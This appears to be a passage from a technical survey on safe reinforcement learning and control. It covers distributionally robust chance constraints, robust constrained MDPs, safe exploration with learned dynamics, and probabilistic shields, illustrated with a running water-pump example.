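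In some function classes, a curve's values inside the tested range also tightly constrain its values outside it. Curves in the bell-shaped kernel's class are so smooth that their exact values on any interval, however short, determine them everywhere. In principle, perfect readings below setting 30 would determine the margin at 60. But this works only if the real curve belongs to the class, which is the assumption in question, and even slight noise makes such a long extrapolation useless.

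Finally, the argument applies only to data from the system that has to stay safe. A manufacturer can run an identical pump on a test bench until something breaks, and use the results to choose L. The engineers must then assume instead that the installed pump behaves like the one on the bench. They can compare the two at settings up to 30, but a resonance at 47 may come from the waterworks' pipes, which the bench does not have.

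## Constraints that must hold for a whole set of distributions

The bounds in the last two sections restrict an unknown function. But when customers open and close their taps, the pump's margin at any one setting varies from minute to minute, and a chance constraint then depends on a probability distribution that the engineers can only estimate. Their estimate is the *nominal* distribution P̂. To allow for its errors, they can choose an *ambiguity set* 𝒜 of distributions around P̂ and require

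max over P in 𝒜 of P(violation) ≤ ε.

A *distributionally robust* chance constraint requires the violation probability to be at most ε for every distribution in a set 𝒜. It guarantees nothing if the true distribution lies outside 𝒜, so the main premise is that 𝒜 was chosen to contain it.

### Three kinds of ambiguity set

| Set | Distributions P that it contains | Error it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Known moments | All those with mean μ and covariance Σ | A wrong shape, such as tails that are too light |
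| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | All those with KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/P̂(x)) ≤ r | Wrong frequencies for outcomes that P̂ already includes |
| Wasserstein ball | All those with W(P, P̂) ≤ r, where W is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn P̂ into P | Outcomes whose values are somewhat off, as with a miscalibrated gauge |

In a KL ball, an event with nominal probability p can have any probability q that satisfies

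q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

With r = 0.01, a nominal violation probability of 1% can rise to 2.7%. Keeping the worst case at 1% requires a nominal probability of about 0.16%.

A Wasserstein radius is easier to interpret because it has the units of the outcome, here pressure. Suppose every recorded margin above the limit is at least 0.5. Probability must then move down by at least 0.5 to create a violation, so a radius of r allows violations with probability at most r/0.5. The constraint with ε = 1% therefore holds for any radius up to 0.005. A gauge that always reads 0.005 too high would account for that entire radius.

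### The price of knowing only the mean and variance

Let X be the drop in pressure below the average margin, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any c > 0, a drop of at least kσ implies (X + cσ)² ≥ (k + c)²σ², so Markov's inequality gives

P(X ≥ kσ) ≤ (1 + c²)/(k + c)².

The best choice is c = 1/k, which reduces the bound to 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives the safety margin, in standard deviations:

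k = √((1 − ε)/ε).

| ε | Margin for any shape | Margin for a bell curve | Worst case if the shape is wrong and the engineers use the bell-curve margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | √99 ≈ 9.95 | 2.33 | 16% |
| 5% | √19 ≈ 4.36 | 1.64 | 27% |

No smaller margin works for every distribution shape. The margin might fall 9.95σ below its average in 1% of minutes and sit 0.1σ above it in the rest, which gives the right mean and variance.

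On the gentle curve from earlier, the average margin is 1.1 at setting 30 and falls by 0.02 with each unit above that. If the engineers know this curve and σ is 0.1, the margin required for a bell curve allows settings up to 73, while the margin required for a distribution of any shape allows settings only up to 35. Whether the stricter limit is worthwhile depends on what causes the drops. Many small customers acting separately produce something close to a bell curve, but one factory that occasionally opens a large valve does not.

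The wider margin also gives some protection when the estimate of σ is wrong. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the 1% guarantee weakens to 3.9% with the wider margin, and to 12% with the narrow margin and a normal distribution.

### Choosing the radius from data

A set has *finite-sample coverage* if it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. The violation probability is then at most ε at confidence level 1 − δ. The radius needed for coverage shrinks as the number of samples n grows, roughly like 1/n for a KL ball over a few outcomes, but generally only like n^(−1/D) for a Wasserstein ball over outcomes with D ≥ 3 components. With ten components, halving the Wasserstein radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

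These results compare P̂ with the distribution that produced the samples. If the controller will operate under a different distribution, the theorem does not apply, and collecting more data makes the problem worse because the set shrinks around the wrong distribution. Engineers who can bound the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions can add that bound to the radius, but they must get it from a source other than the data.

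*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) is about a vehicle that must avoid moving obstacles. The vehicle's sensors can take several samples of where an obstacle might be, so a standard bound gives the radius of the set of distributions for the obstacle's position. The vehicle's own position also has a distribution, but that distribution changes over time and each moment supplies only one draw from it, so the bound can't be used there. Instead, a tracking controller counteracts model errors quickly enough to keep the true distribution within a known Wasserstein distance of the nominal one. The planner adds this distance to the obstacle's radius. The resulting guarantee limits the risk at each planning step, but not between steps or over the whole trip, and it assumes that the obstacles do not react to the vehicle.

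### A hazard that never appears in the data

Suppose the controller has recorded 1,000 minutes at a setting without a violation, so P̂ gives violations zero probability. Every P in the KL ball above must also give them zero probability, because KL(P ‖ P̂) is infinite if P allows an outcome that P̂ excludes. The constraint is then satisfied at any radius, even if violations are possible. A chi-squared ball, which limits Σ (P(x) − P̂(x))²/P̂(x), has the same problem.

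Reversing the divergence removes this problem, because KL(P̂ ‖ P) remains finite when P adds new outcomes. In a ball of radius r, an unseen hazard can have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). Lu and Yi's confidence set for power grids uses this direction. With two outcomes, 1,000 safe minutes and δ = 1%, their formula gives a radius of 0.0115, so the hazard could still have a probability of 1.1%. The controller would need about 1,160 safe minutes to certify a limit of 1%.

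A *total variation* ball limits ½ Σ |P(x) − P̂(x)| to at most r, so it allows probability r to be shifted to any outcome, including unseen hazards. If r is greater than ε, no setting passes the test, even those the operators have used for years. A Wasserstein ball is more selective because it allows more probability on hazards close to recorded outcomes than on distant ones. That makes sense for pressure, which varies continuously. For a discrete event such as a jammed valve, someone has to decide how far "jammed" is from "working", and the guarantee depends on that distance. A moment set can also include unseen hazards, but a variance estimated from data without the hazard may be too small.

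### Data that the agent's choices have shaped

A learning agent's data rarely come from the distribution it will face next, because each new action changes that distribution. For example, a pump controller might try high settings only at night, when demand is steady. Its records for those settings would then show small pressure drops, and a ball of distributions centered on those records could exclude the distribution of pressure drops at breakfast time.

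The controller in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control* (Kandel and Moura, 2020) starts with a randomly initialised neural network as its model and must stay safe in its only episode. It collects the model's prediction errors, builds a Wasserstein ball around their empirical distribution, and tightens the safety limit enough to cover the worst distribution in the ball. As the model improves, the errors shrink and the controller relaxes the limit. Kandel and Moura tested the method in simulation on fast battery charging and on driving around obstacles.

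The approach covers exploration but relies on demanding assumptions. The controller must start with one action known to be safe, and the safe trajectories must allow it to experiment, a condition that Kandel and Moura admit is hard to verify. The errors the controller has recorded come from states it has already visited, so they represent its next error only if the model is about as accurate in the new state. This is least likely when the agent is exploring.

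An error in the model's structure can also leave the true distribution outside the set. Suppose a main bursts only if two pumps surge in the same minute, and each surges in 1% of minutes. Engineers who treat the pumps as independent calculate a risk of 0.01%, but if the same customers cause both surges, the risk is 1%. Separate ambiguity sets for each pump would not help, since the estimate for each pump is already correct. A KL ball around the joint distribution would include the true distribution only if its radius were at least 0.056, and engineers could not tell from the separate records that it needs to be that large. The vehicle controller of Hakobyan and colleagues also relies on a structural assumption, that the unknown forces act through the same channels as the controls, so that the controls can cancel them.

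### Robust decision processes

In a *robust Markov decision process*, each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. The usual assumption is *rectangularity*, which means that the worst case can choose a distribution for each state and action independently:

𝒫 = product of 𝒫(s, a) over all s and a.

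The worst-case value V of a policy that takes action a in state s then satisfies

V(s) = reward(s, a) + min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′),

so a planner can again work backwards one step at a time. Lu and Yi's worst-case recursion for the remaining safety budget was a calculation of this kind.

Rectangularity often makes the set too pessimistic. If one factory causes all the surges, the surge rate might be 5% or 15%, but it is the same in every state. A rectangular set also includes models in which the rate is 15% wherever a surge does harm and 5% wherever it helps. But without an assumption like rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard, as Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*.

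The pessimism also accumulates, because the worst-case distribution in a total variation ball can add a small risk of an unseen failure at every step.

A *robust CMDP* adds a cost budget that the policy must meet under every model in the set. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that the definition must also specify when the worst case is chosen. A *static* adversary fixes one model before the episode, while a *dynamic* one can choose again at each step after seeing what has happened. The best achievable value in ordinary robust MDPs is the same against either adversary. In robust CMDPs, however, the best action may depend on how much of the budget remains, and a policy that uses this information can meet the constraint against a static adversary but violate it against a dynamic one.

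The dynamic version is the safer choice, because a policy that satisfies it also satisfies the constraint under any single model in the set. It also covers some structural errors in the model. For example, if the pump's next state depends on a pressure wave that the model leaves out, the guarantee still holds as long as the next-state distribution, given everything observed so far, stays inside 𝒫(s, a).

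Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining budget to the state, much as Lu and Yi do. With a simulator that can sample any state and action, about |S||A|T⁵/ν² samples are enough to learn a policy that exceeds the budget by at most ν in the worst case. Its worst-case reward is within ν of that of the best policy that meets the budget on every possible trajectory, which is a stricter requirement than meeting it on average. The guarantee covers only the finished policy.

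### Why a penalty weight can fail

Methods for ordinary CMDPs often replace the constraint with a penalty weight λ. This works because of *strong duality*, which means that with the right λ, the best penalised score equals the best reward under the constraint. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which strong duality fails for robust CMDPs. The example is easy to restate with a pump.

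The pump is either pumping, which earns 1 per step, or flushing its filter, which earns nothing but is needed for safety. After a flush it always returns to pumping. While pumping, the controller requests a flush with probability x, and a request succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. Each later step counts half as much as the one before. The worst case for reward is that requests succeed 75% of the time, and the worst case for safety is 25%:

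worst-case reward = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875x)

worst-case flushing = 0.125x/(0.5 + 0.0625x).

Ma and colleagues require a flushing total of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 0.22, so we use a requirement of 0.1 instead. The controller then needs x = 0.42 and earns 1.727. If we replace the constraint with a bonus of λ per unit of guaranteed flushing, the best x is either 0 or 1 for every λ. The method therefore swings between never flushing and flushing as often as possible, and never settles on 0.42. The smallest score it can reach by adjusting λ is 1.755, which is more than any x can earn under the constraint.

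If engineers knew the success probability, reward and flushing would always add up to 2, so the trade-off between them would be a straight line and there would be no gap. The gap arises because the two worst cases involve different pumps, which bends the line inwards.

A coin toss before the start would also close the gap here. A controller that always requests flushes in 45% of runs and never requests them in the other 55% meets the requirement on average and earns 1.755. But more than half of its runs would have no flushing at all. The same objection applies to the coin toss of Li and colleagues.

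Two newer algorithms avoid the penalty weight, but their guarantees cover only the policy they return. Ma and colleagues update the policy to reduce a constraint violation if there is one, and otherwise to increase reward. Their method can miss the optimum by an amount proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. In a grid world with a firm floor in training and a slippery one in testing, it learned a longer route away from the obstacles, while a non-robust version took the short one. Ganguly and colleagues minimise the larger of the scaled objective and the worst constraint violation. They prove that about 1/ν² updates give a policy that is within ν of the optimum and has no worst-case violation, provided that the agent can evaluate worst cases accurately and knows how much slack the constraint leaves.

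### Learning a robust policy by acting

Most of these results need a simulator that can start in any state. In *online* distributionally robust learning, the agent has to explore a training environment by acting in it and find a policy that works in every environment in the ambiguity set. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that this can be impossible.

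In one example, training always keeps the agent in a good state, but there is also a bad state where one of two actions offers a better chance of recovery. A total variation ball of radius r includes environments that send the agent to the bad state with probability r, so a robust policy has to know which action is better. The agent cannot learn this because it never visits the bad state during training. Whatever algorithm it uses, the worst-case reward it loses over K episodes of T steps is at least proportional to rTK. With a simulator, a few queries would solve the problem.

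An agent that explores safely has the same difficulty because it deliberately avoids emergencies. The better it avoids them during training, the less it learns about handling them.

Lu and colleagues show that learning becomes feasible if the worst state has zero value whatever the agent does, for example because a burst pipe ends the episode. The agent then has nothing to learn in that state. About min(T, 1/r) · T²|S||A|/ν² episodes are enough to learn a policy whose worst-case reward is within ν of the best possible.

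In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace this assumption with a measure of difficulty, C, which is the largest ratio of the chance of visiting a state in the worst case to the chance of visiting it in training. They prove that the lost reward grows at least as fast as √(CK) for total variation, KL and chi-squared sets, and their algorithm matches this dependence on C and K. In their hardest examples, C is exponential in the number of actions.

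C can become very large even when every model in the set stays within the support of the training data. Suppose an emergency happens only after 20 busy minutes in a row, and each minute in training is independently busy half the time. The agent then sees the emergency in about one of every million training episodes. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 around each minute's training distribution includes a model in which every minute is busy, so the emergency is certain. Each additional busy minute required before the emergency doubles the training the agent needs to see it once.

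Papers disagree about whether rarely visited states always cause this problem. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) argues that they do not for chi-squared and KL sets. It reports that about T⁵(1 + r)|S||A|/ν² samples suffice for chi-squared sets without further assumptions, and proves a matching lower bound. That figure grows only polynomially with T, which is hard to reconcile with a chain whose last state becomes exponentially rare. For KL sets, the paper's lower bound is inversely proportional to the smallest relevant transition probability, and its upper bound also contains a factor of e^(2T²). *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to large state spaces and assumes that the worst case never leaves the support of the training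 data.

All four papers prove bounds on lost reward, but none imposes a safety constraint on training, so an agent could meet any of these bounds and still burst pipes while it learns.

### Robust constraints during exploration

Nakka, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems*, used the moment formula for exploration itself. Their simulated spacecraft robot has to learn an unknown friction force while it flies around obstacles. A learned model predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of its state, and the planner keeps the robot on the safe side of each obstacle, written aᵀx + b ≤ 0, by requiring

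aᵀμ + b + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(aᵀΣa) ≤ 0.

Within this limit, it can choose either an efficient trajectory or one that passes through states where the model is most uncertain. The robot flies the trajectory, adds the new data to the model, and repeats.

With ε = 5%, the information-seeking trajectories collided in 227 of 1,000 trials in the first round and in 107 after 15 rounds. The efficient trajectories collided in 51 and then 38. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 699 and then 563, so the margin clearly helped, but the collision rate of the information-seeking trajectories stayed above 5%. One reason is that the constraint applies at each moment, so the risk adds up over a 40-second flight. The other is that the formula allows for any shape of distribution but assumes the mean and covariance are correct, and the model was least reliable where the robot went to learn. Nakka and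 colleagues prove that errors in the model shift the safety limit by an amount that shrinks as the model improves.

They therefore added a filter that overrides the controls near an obstacle. They report no collisions in 20 flights with the filter, which rules out only collision rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence.

A further problem is that other agents may respond to what the learner does. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) give the example of a car merging into a busy lane. If it merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up and close the gap. A fixed ambiguity set does not describe these responses, because they depend on the car's policy. Ganguly et al. model the other drivers as an opponent with its own policy, and learn how the car's and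 the opponent's actions together determine the next state.

The theorem covers exploration in the long run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gross violation over all training episodes grows more slowly than the number of episodes, though early episodes may be unsafe. The theorem requires a model whose error bands contain the true dynamics everywhere. During training, the algorithm chooses the opponent's behaviour as well as the car's, which is possible in a simulator or on a test track but not on a public road.

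## When the agent must also learn how the world responds

Some of the methods in the previous section need a model of how the state changes after each action. Often no such model is available, so the agent has to estimate one from data and plan with it while it is still inaccurate. This problem arises with the pump once pressure waves matter, because the margin then depends on how strong a returning wave is.

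An unknown margin curve was easier to handle because misjudging the margin at one setting did not change where the next trial started. When the agent learns the dynamics, each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors carry over.

### How a small error grows

Let e_t be the gap between the predicted and the true state after t steps. Suppose a single prediction is off by at most w, and two nearby states move apart by a factor of at most L per step. Then e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + w, so after h steps

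e_h ≤ w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1)).

With w = 0.01 and L = 1.1, the sum in brackets is 15.9 after ten steps, so the gap can reach 0.16. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) base their analysis in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* on a bound of this kind, with the largest possible noise added to w.

| Steps ahead | Largest gap, L = 0.9 | Largest gap, L = 1 | Largest gap, L = 1.1 |
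|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

If L is below 1, the system damps disturbances and the gap never exceeds w/(1 − L). If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially, so a long forecast is useless. L depends on the policy as well as the machine, since a policy that keeps steering back to its planned path can bring L below 1.

The agent therefore has to consider a set of possible states for each future step, and it can act on a plan only if every state in those sets is safe. As the sets grow, the agent rejects more plans that would be safe on the real system.

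### Safe now, with no safe way to continue

Suppose the pump's margin is 0.5 and falling, and the controller can reduce the rate of fall by at most 0.05 per second each second. If the margin is falling by 0.2 per second, it drops by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 over the next three seconds and levels off at 0.2. If it is falling by 0.3 per second, the gauge shows the same safe margin at the start, but the margin then drops by 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and the pump breaks its limit in the third second whatever the controller does.

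An agent with dynamics must therefore consider more than the next state. An *invariant set* is a set of safe states in which a known policy can keep the system forever. A *backup policy* is a known safe way of acting that the agent can return to, used here to bring the system back to the invariant set. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, calls a state *recoverable* if the agent can take the action it wants, hand control to the backup policy, and reach the invariant set within N steps without a violation. Noise makes the outcome random, so in practice the agent checks whether the probability of success is high enough.

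A model error can make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. If, according to its model, the controller can reduce the rate of fall by 0.08 per second each second, the predicted total drop in the second case is only 0.42, which would keep the pump within its limit.

### Plans that are safe under every model

One way to allow for such errors is to keep a confidence set of models and follow only plans that are safe under all of them. Suppose that raising the pump's setting by s units sends back a wave that briefly cuts the margin by r·s, and the data are consistent with any r between 0.02 and 0.10. With a margin of 0.5, the controller can raise the setting by 5 units at once, since the cut is 0.5 even under the worst model. Measuring the returning wave might narrow the range to between 0.02 and 0.04. If the margin is again 0.5 once the wave has passed, the controller can then raise the setting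 by 12 units at once.

Prajapat and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for systems that nobody can reset to a starting position. The agent models each component of the next state with a Gaussian process, and its confidence set contains every function that stays inside the error bands at all states and actions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It looks for a policy that, under every model in the set and every possible noise value, respects all limits and ends in the invariant set.
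2. It also requires that, under at least one of the models, the policy leads to a state where the bands are still wide.
3. It runs the policy, records what happens and narrows the bands.
4. It stops exploring when no policy meets both requirements.

In the second step, an agent with a wrong model may miss the state it wants to measure, whereas the controller of the simple pump could always choose its setting. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent learns something anyway. If the real trajectory stays close to the predicted one, the agent reaches a state where the dynamics are nearly as uncertain as at its target. If the trajectory departs from the prediction by more than the error bound allows, the model must have been poor at some state along the way, and the agent has just taken a measurement there.

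For this argument to work, the bands at the target must be wide enough to survive a near miss. Let η be the largest possible noise, ε_c the width at which a measurement still counts as informative, and L_w the rate at which the width can change between neighbouring states. For a plan of H steps, the target's width must be at least

ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η)(1 + (L + L_w) + … + (L + L_w)^(H−1)).

With ε_c = η = 0.01, L = 1.1 and L_w = 0.1, this is 0.06 for ten steps and 2.4 for thirty. An agent that plans thirty steps ahead on such a system would stop exploring while its model was still very rough. Noise also limits the precision the agent can reach.

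The assumptions resemble those of SafeOpt, with one unknown function for each component of the state. Engineers need a kernel and a valid norm bound for every component, as well as a slope limit for the dynamics. The noise must be bounded and have light tails. The agent must start in a known invariant set and be able to steer from any state in that set to any other in a fixed time, under every model that the data allow.

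Under these premises, Prajapat and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the state and the controls stay within their limits at every time step, indefinitely and without resets. Exploration also stops after a finite number of rounds. By then the agent can certify every policy that is safe by a small margin and connected by a continuous path of such policies to the ones it could certify at the start. As with the pump's resonance, the agent cannot reach safe policies on the far side of an unsafe region.

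A second version of the algorithm, SageDynX, learns only what its task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can guarantee, and stops exploring when the two are close. It also replans as soon as it has an informative measurement. It always keeps a safe route back to the invariant set but does not have to return. This version also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the invariant set to within ε_c.

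Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation, over ten random seeds, on a drone with six state variables and a racing car with four. It lost about a tenth as much reward as two alternatives, one that never updated its model and one that explored before pursuing the task. Each control calculation for the car took about 32 milliseconds. The program checks a finite sample of models because checking every function in a confidence set is impossible.

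### Expected costs in repeated episodes

Two related methods let the agent start afresh after each episode and limit only its expected total cost, J ≤ d, so individual episodes can still contain violations.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) begins with a set of policies known to be safe. It first explores without regard to reward, choosing the safe policy that visits the most uncertain states, and then maximises reward within the enlarged safe set. To certify a new policy, it takes the worst-case cost of a policy already in the set and adds a bound on how much the cost could change between the two. The bound serves the same purpose as the slope limit in SafeOpt, but it is very strict, because a slightly different action may lead to a different next state, after which the rest of the episode could go badly. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each cost at most 1, the noise has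 a standard deviation of 0.1, and the dynamics have a slope limit of 1. Changing every action by 0.00001 then uses up one unit of the cost budget.

The theorem of As and colleagues assumes Gaussian noise, limits on the slopes of the dynamics and the cost, and a valid norm bound. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every executed policy has an expected cost of at most d, and after enough episodes the agent finds a policy whose reward is within a chosen distance ν of the best reachable reward. The number of episodes needed grows like T⁶/ν², apart from terms that grow more slowly, so doubling the episode length T multiplies that number by at least 64.

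As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement. Their program certifies a policy directly from its estimated worst-case cost. With Gaussian processes, it incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of learning on a simulated pendulum or on a cart that balances a pole. When the same program planned with the average model and ignored uncertainty, it did incur safety costs, but it reached a higher final reward.

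Vignola and colleagues argue that the usual shortcuts for estimating a worst-case cost lose the guarantee. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. After each episode it clips every function to the latest error bands, and it runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M functions. It also requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, which has no effect when the most rewarding policy is already informative enough.

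The proof needs at least one of the M functions to lie within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. The tightening Δ then covers the remaining difference. With n_x components in the state and a norm bound B, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−n_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where φ(ζ) is a positive number that grows as ζ shrinks. Combined with the confidence level of the error bands, this gives the theorem: with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. The proof also needs Gaussian noise and an initial policy that stays some way under budget in every model allowed at the start.

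These formulas are far from what a computer can do. For two state components, δ = 1% and the norm bound of 5 from the pump example, M must exceed 300 billion even if φ(ζ) is zero. The tightening is

Δ = ζ√n_x · T²C_max/σ,

where C_max is the largest cost of a step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For 100 steps, C_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping Δ to one unit requires ζ to be about 0.000007, which in turn makes φ(ζ) large. Vignola and colleagues reply that the bound covers the worst case for a very general class of problems, and that far fewer samples suffice in practice. They used 30 in their tests on the pendulum and the cart, and the agent stayed within budget in all five runs of each.

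### Falling back on a cautious policy

An agent can monitor risk during an episode and switch to a backup policy when the risk gets too high, instead of certifying a whole policy in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* does this for expected costs with the SOOPER algorithm. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup policy. If the total is below the budget d, it takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

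For example, a pump controller with a budget of 10 overloaded minutes may have used 4. If a bold change of setting followed by the cautious timetable would cost at most 5 more, the total is 9 and the controller can go ahead. If the estimate is 7, the timetable takes over. (The algorithm also discounts later costs, which this example ignores.)

The pessimistic estimate consists of the cost predicted by the average model plus a penalty for every uncertain state along the way. The theorem sets the size of this penalty at

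λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n_x) · β/σ,

where C is the larger of the maximum step cost and the maximum of the kernel, γ is the discount factor and β is the multiplier of the error bands. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, four state components, β = 9 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 27,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 in a single state then adds 27 to the estimated cost, so an agent with a budget of 10 would hand over to the backup policy almost everywhere until its model was extremely precise.

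The agent learns its own policy inside the learned model, where mistakes cause no real damage. A simulated episode ends whenever the backup policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives the reward that the backup policy is guaranteed to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup policy when a better safe option exists.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. The paper also proves that the total reward lost over N episodes grows more slowly than N. It assumes Gaussian noise, slope limits, a norm bound, and a backup policy that is safe under every initial model and, from every state, costs no more than the best safe policy. This last condition is hard for the pump's timetable to meet, because operators designed it for calm pipes and it would also have to damp pressure waves that it would never have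 caused.

On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the backup policy, SOOPER kept its measured average cost within budget throughout learning. It then learned to drive a real remote-controlled racing car around three tyres, making 60 control decisions per second and using a backup policy trained in a simulator. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the backup policy's reward, and the reported costs stayed within budget.

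### Shielding with a recovery check

A *shield* replaces an agent's proposed action when the action's estimated risk is too high. Goodall's shield applies the definition of a recoverable state directly. It uses the learned model to predict the state after the proposed action and after each of N further steps under the backup policy, then surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that reflects noise and model uncertainty. The shield allows the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

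Two theorems support this. The first assumes that the agent starts in the invariant set, that the backup policy can keep it there, and that the shield allows an action at step t only if recovery fails with probability at most ε_t. By the union bound, the chance of any violation over T steps is then at most the sum of the ε_t. With ε_t = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is 10%. The second theorem gives conditions under which the ellipsoids can be used to prove recoverability. The system and the backup policy must have slope limits, the error bands must be valid with probability 1 − δ, and each predicted distribution must be close enough to a bell curve that its skewness and heavier tails do not matter.

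The last condition is a weak point because a nonlinear system distorts a bell curve into some other shape. Goodall replies that the predicted sets looked broadly Gaussian in most of the test environments. But an ε_t of 0.0001 concerns the far tails, where small differences in shape matter most and simulations provide the least data. The program also applies ε_t separately at each predicted step, although a recoverable state must stay safe over the whole return. By the union bound, a return of 100 steps could carry up to 100 times the intended risk.

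At the end of training, the shielded agent had no recorded violations in any of ten simulated tasks, over five runs each. The reward it gave up varied by task. In one task with obstacles, it earned 22.9, while an agent trained with a penalty for violations earned 34.2 but was never safe. In a task that required moving a cart while balancing a pole, the shielded agent earned 30.7, while an agent limited only in its expected cost earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

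These figures describe the agents after training. Early in training, before the model was well calibrated, the shield failed to prevent some violations. Goodall describes these violations as temporary and reports that calibration is often quick, but an exploring agent is most at risk during this period.

In the largest test, a hopping robot with eleven observed variables stayed perfectly safe because the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup policy kept the robot upright for 1,000 steps and earned the full reward for staying up. Goodall concludes that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup policy and the size of the invariant set, and that finding large enough sets for complex robots is an open problem. Building the backup policy and the invariant set also requires knowing a good deal about a system that is supposed to be unknown.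 For the hopping robot, the backup policy came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own equations.

### Shields that ration risk

When the states relevant to safety are few enough to list, a shield can use transition probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents such a shield for agents that know these probabilities. The agent has a risk budget, which is the probability of a safety violation it is still allowed. Before acting, it assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No state's budget may be lower than the smallest violation probability achievable from that state.

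*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends this to unknown transition probabilities. The method samples every action in every state, calculates an interval for each transition probability, and requires the budget rule to hold for the worst probabilities in those intervals, as in a robust MDP.

For the pump, suppose the budget is 2%. A high setting may cause a surge, after which even the best response has a 15% risk of a violation. Without a surge, the remaining risk is 0.5%. If a surge has a probability of at most 10%, the worst-case risk is

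0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.95%,

and the shield allows the setting. If the data allow a surge probability of 12%, the risk is 2.24% and the shield blocks it. A shield that used the best single estimate, say 8%, would allow the setting in either case.

By the main theorem, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield has a violation probability of at most ε over the whole run, during learning and afterwards. The intervals contain the true probabilities at a confidence level that the engineers choose. For a given set of models, the shield also allows policies that earn almost as much as any safe policy could. As the intervals shrink, this also holds for the real system under some further conditions.

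The engineers cannot prove from samples alone that an unseen transition is impossible, so they must know which transitions can occur, or a minimum probability for those that do. Like Lu and Yi's method, this one needs a simulator for the sampling, so it protects the agent only once the shield exists.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shields on two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and a 95% confidence level. The shields met the required safety level whenever they could be built, but small samples sometimes made the intervals too wide to build one. Shields based on single estimates earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level with small and moderate samples. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 were safe, that would rule out only violation rates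 above about 18%, at 95% confidence, so the safety claim depends much more on the theorem than on the tests.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a simulator that can start in any state. The agent collects its data by running episodes from the initial state and recomputes the shield as the intervals shrink. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and the environment must be finite and unchanging.

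Learning the risks while acting creates a conflict that sampling in advance avoids. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper estimate and blocks the action, so the agent may never get the data that would show the action is acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the lower estimate and allows the action, which produces the data but may exceed the limit. Brorholt and colleagues study both kinds of shield, but only the robust one protects against errors in the estimates.

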